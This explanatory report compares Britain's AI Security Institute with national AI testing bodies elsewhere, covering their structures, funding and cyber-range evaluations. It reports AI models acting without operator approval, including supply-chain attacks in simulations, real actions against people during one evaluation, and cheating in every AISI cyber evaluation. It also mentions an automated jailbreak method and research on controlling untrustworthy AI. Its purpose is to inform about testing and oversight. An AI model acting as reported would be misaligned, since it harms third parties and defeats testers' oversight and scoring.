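# National frontier AI testing bodies: how countries have copied the British institute, and how the United States funds its own

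## What a national AI testing body does and how Britain built the first

A national AI testing body is a state-backed organisation that examines the most capable AI models for serious risks, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. It reports to its own government and to the companies that build the models, and it publishes some of its findings. Britain founded the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are abbreviated to AISI. The United States announced its own institute the same month as Britain, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia are among the countries that followed. These bodies differ considerably in their funding, legal basis and access to the models. Any comparison starts with AISI because most of the later founders had it as an example when they designed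 their own.

### Testing, and who else does it

National AI testing bodies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. The term is relative, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 would be unremarkable now.

An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Many measure capability, or what the model can do if someone directs it to try. Others test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In September 2026, for instance, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) without its operators' approval, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

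An evaluation can also test a model's safeguards, the measures to stop people from using any dangerous abilities it has. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen what goes in and out), monitor accounts and ban users. AISI's staff test these safeguards by attacking them. In February 2026 they published an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a system's defences across many requests.

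Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester use a model before its release, while the developer can still fix any weaknesses found. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on the developer's control over access, and that anyone who holds the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. At the end of that year it published two such tests, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1, both carried out jointly with the US institute.

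Regulators, standards bodies and developers' own safety teams do work that resembles a national testing body's, but their roles differ. A regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Office, for example, may demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. AISI cannot order companies to act or punish them. A standards body sets out how things should be done and does not need to test models itself. The American institute is harder to classify, because it tests models but is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that works mainly on measurement and standards. A developer's safety team has the earliest and fullest access to a model and can argue inside the company for holding it back, but its members are paid by the company that wants to sell it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister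 who founded AISI, was referring to this conflict of interest when he said that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework".

Private evaluators come closest to AISI in their daily work. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete on its own. Irregular, a security company, published its own test of a frontier model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Their methods differ little from AISI's, and AISI has run a study with Irregular on how a test's computing budget changes its result. AISI differs from these groups in its official status. It answers to ministers, receives public funding, and can call on the state's security specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority on defending computer networks.

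### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and put under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth stayed on as head of the institute.

AISI spent its early months mostly on hiring. Its progress reports show that by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test.

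Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said the institute was concerned with serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took the new name as a sign that AISI would leave questions like algorithmic bias and freedom of speech to others.

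It is hard to say how much AISI's work changed with its name, but it seems to have added an emphasis on crime and dropped less than the new name implied. Its first technical report, published under the old name in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, how well models act as autonomous agents, and the strength of safeguards. After the renaming, AISI published on how AI might enable future crimes (July 2025), on AI-generated child abuse material (December 2025), and on how to measure the help that models give to fraudsters (early 2026). It also continued research that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense, including a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters and another on models' habit of flattering their users.

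AISI's place in government changed again in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government moved responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the civil service's own adoption of AI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. Civil Service World also reported AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

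Some accounts place AISI instead under the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created at the same time. That office overlaps with the Cabinet Office, since it houses 10 Downing Street, the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister, and a new AI Taskforce. But the official wording for AISI is only "the Cabinet Office". AISI's website still showed the old department's name on 30 November, at the foot of a letter from AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, oversees the institute, and the autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to the trade association techUK in *Budget Bytes*.

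### The parts another country could copy

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in roughly their first year and found that they shared the same basic features. Each was a technical institution inside government, responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, but they also did research, contributed to standards, and acted as a go-between for governments, industry and outside researchers.

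Technical staff are probably the hardest part of AISI to reproduce. It competes for people whom AI companies pay far more. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count recruiting them into government on lower salaries among its main achievements. The roles are more like those in a research laboratory than a ministry. By 2024 AISI had a chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a chief technology officer, Jade Leung. Its researchers publish on cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, how AI influences people, the transparency of models, and "control", the study of how to keep an AI system in check even if it is not trustworthy. A red team attacks safeguards and probes for bad behaviour, and engineers maintain the platform that runs all the tests.

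The software, by contrast, costs a newcomer almost nothing. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models, as open source, so anyone may use and alter the code. A tester using Inspect writes down the task, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule, and can then run the same test on different models. The framework handles long exchanges between tester and model, and it can have a second model mark answers that a simple rule can't score.

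AISI has kept adding to this. In November 2024 it released a library of dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in August 2025 a toolkit for sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments where a model can try dangerous things without reaching the outside world. A later tool, Inspect Scout, helps researchers read through the long records that tests produce. In June 2026 AISI opened up more of its internal research software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits in several parts of the world use these tools. A new institute could use them from its first day.

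Other countries can also easily copy AISI's practice of publishing its work. AISI releases results on particular models, descriptions of its methods and, since December 2025, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of testing. Some of its research appears in the scientific literature, including a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. AISI also funds outside research, and in February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

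A government cannot copy AISI's access to AI models by its own decision, because developers have to agree to it. AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, it has no legal power to compel a company to share anything. One argument for keeping access voluntary is that a company has less to fear from a tester that cannot fine it, and so may show it more. But the tester then depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. IAPS lists closeness to industry among critics' objections to the institute model, since it might bias an institute's judgement. Critics also worried that the institutes specialise too narrowly and duplicate existing bodies.

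A testing body that cannot give orders has influence only if someone with power listens. In late November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham took the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times, he cited the directors' conclusion that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, which they themselves called highly uncertain. He also said he wanted an agreement on AI among the G20 countries in 2027. The directors had direct access to the head of government, but every decision was still up to Burnham and the companies.

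### The Last Ones, from start to finish

AISI has measured AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to replace its tests as models mastered them. It began with questions in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. It now has 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the highest level would require a human with at least ten years of cybersecurity experience.

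No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May 2026 the narrow tasks barely distinguished the best models from one another. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

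A capture-the-flag task also tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to string together dozens of actions across many machines. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack from start to finish. One of its first two, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines spread over four subnets (sections of the network that an intruder has to cross between). Experts planted a sequence of weaknesses in it that forms a 32-step path from the entry point to the goal.

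A run starts with the model already connected to the network, so the test doesn't cover how an attacker would gain that access. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to survey the network, exploit a vulnerable service, steal credentials, use them to move between machines, reverse-engineer unfamiliar software, and secure further access as it goes.

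The model works through an agent, a simple program that lets it act on a computer. Without human help, the model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. The commands run on Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and AISI's researchers add some specialised ones.

The main limit on each attempt is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. AISI allows up to 100 million, far more than a model can process at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of the record as the run goes on. The researchers score each attempt by counting how many of the 32 steps the model has completed, and they group the steps into nine milestones that mark the important stages of the attack. They usually run ten attempts, because the same model may get stuck early in one and finish in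 the next.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, but its accounts of the range contain no sign that this figure comes from timing people on the full attack. Even for the narrow tasks, AISI had timed humans on only a little over a third and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together with the US institute, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 completed the attack once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that four publicly released closed-weight models had by then completed the range, the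 most capable of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | no figure in the text | AISI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no figure in the text | AISI, May 2026 |
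| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |

A model that succeeds in 3 of only 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as that between 3 and 6 successes would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Stronger evidence of real improvement is that the newer version also completed AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved that range, which centres on industrial control equipment.

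For someone worried about attacks, the exact rate may matter less than whether it is above zero, because an attacker can try again. AISI priced a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs at that price would come to less than a thousand dollars. (Newer models may cost more or less.)

### What a solved range does and does not establish about real attacks

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack small and weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The Last Ones has no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Its builders also deliberately included an attack route, while a model attacking a real network would have to search without knowing whether one exists.

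The testers also switch off the safeguards of closed models for these runs, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. A member of the public who asks the released version for the same attack should still encounter those safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found an exception in Kimi K3, whose safeguards, as supplied, did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

All of that makes the range easier to attack than a real network. But the test can also understate the danger, because models keep making progress as the token limit rises, and an attacker with more money or a better agent program might get further than AISI's researchers did. Failures are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the attempt showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment.

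AISI answered the most obvious of these objections by building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review its design. The range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Help Net Security, in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a separate workstation for administrators and runs automated protection on its machines. The model starts without login credentials and has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research section's chief administrator account.

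The range took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that went to completion, while an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

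Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for these counts. The complaint about planted routes also does not apply to Zero Energy, because the models found ways in that AISI had not put there. In doing so, they ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The simulation still differed from a real company in other ways. One new difference was a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, making the test easier than intended. No security team was on duty. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not run well inside a simulation, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can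 reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Irregular's separate test of GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. The model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two findings need not conflict, since "hardened" covers a wide range of networks, and Zero Energy is probably somewhere in the middle of that range.

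The scores can also be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may therefore have completed a run with the help of a shortcut that the testers didn't intend to allow, and someone has to read the transcript to find out. This is much of the reason AISI builds tools for analysing transcripts.

A test at AISI itself has also once turned into a real attack. In late summer 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, without anyone's approval, during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published a study of why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and described how it had changed the security of its testing environment. It ran the Zero Energy evaluations with the internet switched off.

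## How other countries have organised theirs

Most governments that founded a testing body after Britain called it an AI safety institute or something similar, but a body with such a name may not test models. By August 2026, South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models. Japan's institute, which is nine months older, had produced guides and software and worked on technical standards, but was not known to have tested a frontier model itself. Kenya belongs to the international network of these bodies but has announced no details of an institute.

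### The "first wave" and how the definition has aged

The IAPS report of October 2024, by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute and grouped three of them, Britain, the United States and Japan, as a "first wave". The four criteria in its definition were government status, technical expertise, a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. British preparations for the Bletchley summit had also strongly influenced all three institutes.

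The researchers thought these features helped an institute do its job. A government body has more leverage than a private tester because a company that refuses it access to a model risks stricter rules later. Such a body may also see information that other agencies hold. A narrow remit lets a small group of experts keep up with a fast-moving field, and an institute without regulatory powers avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that come with them. For the same reason, the researchers thought complex bureaucracy was a poor fit for this kind of institute.

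These criteria excluded the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator. Singapore, Canada and France were harder to classify, either because their bodies looked different or because too little was known about them in 2024. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised the definition as covering countries that use the term "AI Safety Institute". However, IAPS counted Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and France's AI Evaluation Center as comparable despite their different names, partly because they had similar purposes and partly because such bodies represented their countries at international meetings on AI safety.

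IAPS called its account a snapshot, and some of it is now out of date. The national institutes still have no regulatory powers, but their mandates have diverged. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. That October, Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that institutes around the world were turning from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Japan's institute has kept a much wider definition of AI safety, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency.

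The division of labour has also changed. In 2024 only AISI had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. IAPS expected Britain and the United States to develop the tests, and Japan to adopt research and evaluations from abroad. It thought the EU and Canada might do the same, given their resources and access to the leading companies. South Korea had not yet opened its institute, which has since evaluated dozens of models.

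A more basic weakness is that a body can have all four features while only writing guidelines and never testing a model. IAPS put evaluations at the core of the first wave, but its evidence for Japan was a description of the institute's role, which mentioned surveys, the study of evaluation methods and the creation of standards. To find out how much of the British design a country has copied, one also has to ask who employs the technical staff, and whether they have tested a frontier model and published the result.

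### Three forms of organisation

AISI is a laboratory inside government. The people who design and run its tests work for the same organisation that advises ministers, so a finding can reach a minister without leaving the civil service. The US institute is broadly similar, but sits inside a standards agency. Such a laboratory can make decisions quickly and keep secrets under one set of rules, but the government has to recruit scarce specialists itself, and a new minister can move or rename the whole organisation.

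A coordinating office leaves most of the technical work to existing agencies. Its small staff agrees priorities with ministries, collects results, writes guidance and represents the country abroad. The government doesn't have to build a new laboratory when it already has several. But researchers at the partner agencies still answer to their own managers, so the central office depends on their cooperation when it needs a test done quickly.

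A research institute or university can also host the testing body as a unit or programme. The unit has its own researchers and can use the host's buildings, administration and computers, while a ministry provides money and policy direction. It can hire people as researchers instead of civil servants. However, its director answers to both the host and the ministry, and its staff are further from the ministers and security agencies who might act on their findings.

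Countries also differed in whether they set up a new organisation or gave an existing one a new task. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* classed the British, American and Japanese institutes as new and the EU and Singaporean bodies as repurposed. New bodies seemed to start faster. Britain's had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. But the think tank also pointed out that Singapore, with an older centre, had already red-teamed a frontier model, so a repurposed institution can also start quickly.

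### Australia and Canada: inside a department

Australia's institute is closest to AISI in its place in government. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 and put it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. The institute's budget is far smaller than AISI's, and by August 2026, less than nine months after the announcement, it was not known to have published any model test of its own. It is too early to say whether Australia will also build a laboratory like AISI's.

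Canada announced its institute in April 2024 and founded it that November within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for its policy. Much of the research happens elsewhere. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds academics across the country, runs a programme of investigator-led projects, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs.

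In 2024 IAPS listed evaluations as the Canadian body's activity, based on a partnership agreement with Britain. Canada's institute is not known to have tested a frontier model on its own since then. Its research programme resembles AISI's grants to outside scientists more than AISI's own testing. Those grants are still part of the British design, and they suit a country with strong universities and no easy way to get early access to American models.

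### Japan: a coordinating office that wants to test

Japan founded its institute in February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a cross-government organisation involving 12 ministries and agencies and five related bodies. Its secretariat works inside IPA, a government agency for information technology that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency.

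A council led by the Cabinet Office sets the government's policy on AI safety, and the institute reports its plans and results to the council. A steering committee then considers the policies for individual projects. Akiko Murakami, the institute's executive director since 2024, chairs the committee. She spent much of her career at IBM Japan, and the institute lists her as still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

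Four of the five related bodies are national research organisations: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The fifth is IPA, which hosts the safety institute. AIST, for example, does its own research on evaluating AI for particular industries, which the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists as a contribution to the partnership. The output is benchmarks, a testing environment and research articles.

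This probably explains why outsiders disagreed on whether the Japanese institute does any research. IAPS wrote that the institute had announced it would not conduct research and development. In the same year, the Centre for Future Generations described the institute's role as research and development. The institute studies evaluation methods and builds software, but leaves much of the scientific research to its partners.

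The Japan AI Safety Institute's main products are for Japanese businesses that want to check their own AI systems. It has published guides on what to evaluate and how to red-team a system, and revised both in March 2025. Companies found it hard to turn such guides into test questions and data, so in September 2025 the institute released an open-source evaluation tool with sample datasets. In October it brought about ten companies into a task force to improve the tool. The institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) mentions reputational risk to developers and providers alongside harm to users, which suggests how commercial its audience is.

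The institute's other work is even further from frontier testing. It helps run Japan's side of the international committee on AI standards, and its staff have chaired the groups that draft Japanese versions of the standards. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on practical uses, which has subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). In early 2026 it published a handbook on responding to AI incidents and a guide for companies that appoint a chief AI officer.

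In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published on 31 March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and acknowledges the drawbacks of this structure. Its many member bodies follow different rules on handling information, and the layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. Limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment harder. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff, against roughly 200 at AISI by its own estimate.

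That is nearly the opposite of the small organisation without complicated procedures that IAPS described, even though Japan was in the group IAPS based its description on. Staff numbers are easier to fix than the members' differing information rules. A developer that lends out an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can see it, and an organisation whose members follow different rules cannot easily give a single answer.

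The government has since decided that the institute should do more testing itself. In its first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, the Cabinet called for technical evaluations of AI models and for the institute's staff to roughly double at once. The institute's plans from March 2026 include an environment for third-party evaluation, which it wants to use to study the misuse of frontier AI. It then had six teams, none with evaluation in its name. By July its organisation chart showed three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

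Cyber risk sped this up. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) links a draft revision of the Basic Plan, released on 19 June, to the arrival of models such as Claude Mythos. The draft gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. According to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, the Cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July, with a direction to expand the institute's capabilities substantially by working with foreign agencies and AI developers.

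Under the draft, the institute would evaluate models' cyber abilities and seek access to the newest models through developers and foreign governments. The government also planned to use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, a South Korean news report. A test would then be useful even if the AI developer changed nothing, because companies whose products the model can attack would have a warning.

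The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and has one with OpenAI too. It is doubtful that such agreements will give it access to the newest models. No organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026, AISI's Henry de Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had no access despite its long record of testing Anthropic's models, so Japan cannot count on getting access to new models either.

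### France and India: two other ways to coordinate

France had an AI Evaluation Center before it had a national institute. The Centre for Future Generations described it in 2024 as a project of Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. It was supposed to develop new evaluations, provide infrastructure for them and run a regular evaluation campaign. On 31 January 2025 the government created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which has a broader membership.

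INESIA brings together existing agencies, so the government did not need to create a new legal entity or hire a full laboratory. Its members include Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government group of data scientists who examine digital platforms. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for business. On paper, INESIA has a stronger base for testing than Japan began with, because testing is already part of ANSSI's and LNE's regular work.

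This also makes it slightly hard to say whether INESIA itself tests frontier models. Its members have the skills to do so, and a test by Inria or LNE could count as INESIA's if they ran it under the institute's programme. However, there is no known published test of a named frontier model by INESIA on its own.

India chose a hub-and-spoke model, with a small centre that distributes work to universities and other partners. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. The ministry had shifted the emphasis from regulation to standards, identifying risks and detecting harm during consultations with companies, universities and civil-society groups in October 2024. The institute's partners are to do research on Indian data that reflects the country's languages and social conditions.

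This is a different problem from the one AISI set out to solve. A model that is no help to a bioweapons maker may still give a Tamil-speaking farmer wrong or biased advice, and testing on a British cyber range would not detect this. India's institute is not known to have published a test of a frontier model. Its design makes more sense for studying how AI systems behave in India than for measuring the limits of what they can do.

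IAPS suspected that France might begin a "second wave" of institutes that gave innovation more weight alongside safety, and that this could appeal to developing countries. India fits that prediction fairly well. But an interest in innovation doesn't clearly separate the later institutes from the earlier ones. Japan's first-wave institute says it should both address risks and drive innovation, and the US institute now has "innovation" in its name.

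### South Korea: many tests, few published

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which oversees AI policy, appointed the first director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. His term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute.

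At the opening, Kim stressed that the institute was not a regulator and said he would make sure safety rules did not become obstacles for Korean companies. A consortium of 24 domestic companies, universities and research bodies started work with the institute as its hub. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported an early complaint that the institute, as an affiliate of ETRI, seemed short of people for international work. Korea AISI's web page *AISI Leadership* compares the institute's role to that of a "sherpa", an experienced guide who goes ahead to find a safe path.

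The institute has still become one of the busier testers outside Britain and the United States. The science ministry said in August 2026 that it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The evaluations included tests of offensive cyber abilities. All of the models were already public. No company had given the institute a model before release, and South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving one.

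Testing after release is especially useful to a country with little bargaining power, because anyone can use a public model without negotiating for access. But it comes too late for the developer to fix weaknesses before the public uses the model. The public version of a closed model also keeps the safeguards that AISI's cyber tests switch off, so a Korean test of the same model could easily underestimate its ability. That matters less if the purpose is to learn what an ordinary user can do.

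Kim's institute at first planned to keep its results private, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. It later published its evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a multimodal model from the Korean internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* described this as the country's first such evaluation and said that the testers had used their own tools. Kanana is not one of the world's most capable models, so other researchers can learn little about frontier risks from the results, but they can compare them with their own.

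The science ministry told Money Today that South Korea leads in publishing evaluations of commercial models. It counted two for Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none for Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. The British count is too low. It matches the joint tests of late 2024, but AISI has since published results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. Perhaps the ministry counted only full safety assessments, not tests of a single ability.

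Its other zeros may depend on the same narrow definition, and they come from a government comparing itself with its peers. They are still useful evidence, since none of the named countries has an obvious counterexample comparable to AISI's long list. However, several of these institutes are named on published reports of joint tests, which makes the zeros a little harder to interpret.

South Korea's next step is probably closer contact with developers. In 2026 its institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI to exchange methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, as well as technical information on testing in Korean, according to Digital Today. The two sides left specific tasks and dates for later, and the published terms do not include early access to models. Kim had told Yoo the previous autumn that he would use a sharp increase in funding in 2026 to expand testing capacity and work more with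 groups such as the American company Scale AI. Kim was also preparing a Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to KDI, a state-backed economic research institute.

### Singapore: an older university centre with a new job

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened in June 2022 to work on technology that lets people and companies trust one another's data and systems. Its partner in government is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency responsible for digital industries.

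IAPS described this as repurposing a government body, but the centre is closer to the Korean form because a university hosts it. Academics can keep doing the research while the agency connects it with policy and business. The centre's tasks in 2024 included testing, the safe design and deployment of models, and content assurance, which means telling people where content came from and whether AI made it. This agenda is still technical, but it is broader than that of AISI, which concentrates on severe risks.

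The Centre for Future Generations credited Singapore with red-teaming a frontier model by 2024, without naming the model. This is the best evidence that Singapore tests such models directly. It seems to conflict with the Korean ministry's claim that Singapore had published no evaluation, though both could be true if the testers kept their results private or the ministry did not count red-teaming. The website of Singapore's institute does have detailed reports from 2025 on two joint exercises by the international network, one on different languages and one on AI agents.

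Singapore has also opened its testing to outsiders. The Japanese institute brought private Japanese security companies to Singapore's AI safety red-teaming challenge in January 2026 to learn the techniques. Including outsiders may be a more useful contribution from a small country than another attempt to repeat AISI's tests, especially where the risk depends on a language that British and American testers do not speak.

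### Kenya, China and the limits of membership

Membership of the international network is an imperfect guide to which countries have a testing body. In July 2026 the Japanese institute listed ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. India was missing, although it has announced an institute and hosted the network's meeting in February 2026. Germany and Italy had signed the original agreement in Seoul but were included only through the EU.

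Kenya is the network's only African member, and Japanese officials exchanged views with their Kenyan counterparts in the year to March 2026. But Kenya has not announced a host, a director or a programme of work for an institute. Because it takes part in discussions on how to test AI but has no known body to do the testing, it does not count as a country that has copied the British institute.

China is not a member of the network, and its closest equivalents to a national testing body are coalitions. The first to attract attention abroad was the Chinese AI Safety Network. In 2024 IAPS found that it had little government involvement and no Chinese-language website. It was unclear whether the projects on its English website came from the coalition, or whether its members would have done the same work without it.

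In February 2025 a group that included Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its members have technical staff who can evaluate models, but China has no publicly known single state body with a mandate to test frontier models and results under its own name. The association does not fully meet the governmental part of IAPS's definition, although the line between a state body and a state-backed research institute is not always clear in China.

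The comparison below shows the national bodies as they stood in the second half of 2026. "None known" means no known tests of named models by the body itself, excluding joint exercises.

| Country | Form | Host | Own tests of frontier models | Published results of own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (for comparison) | Laboratory inside government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | Yes, before and after release | Many |
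| Australia | Unit inside government | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known | None known |
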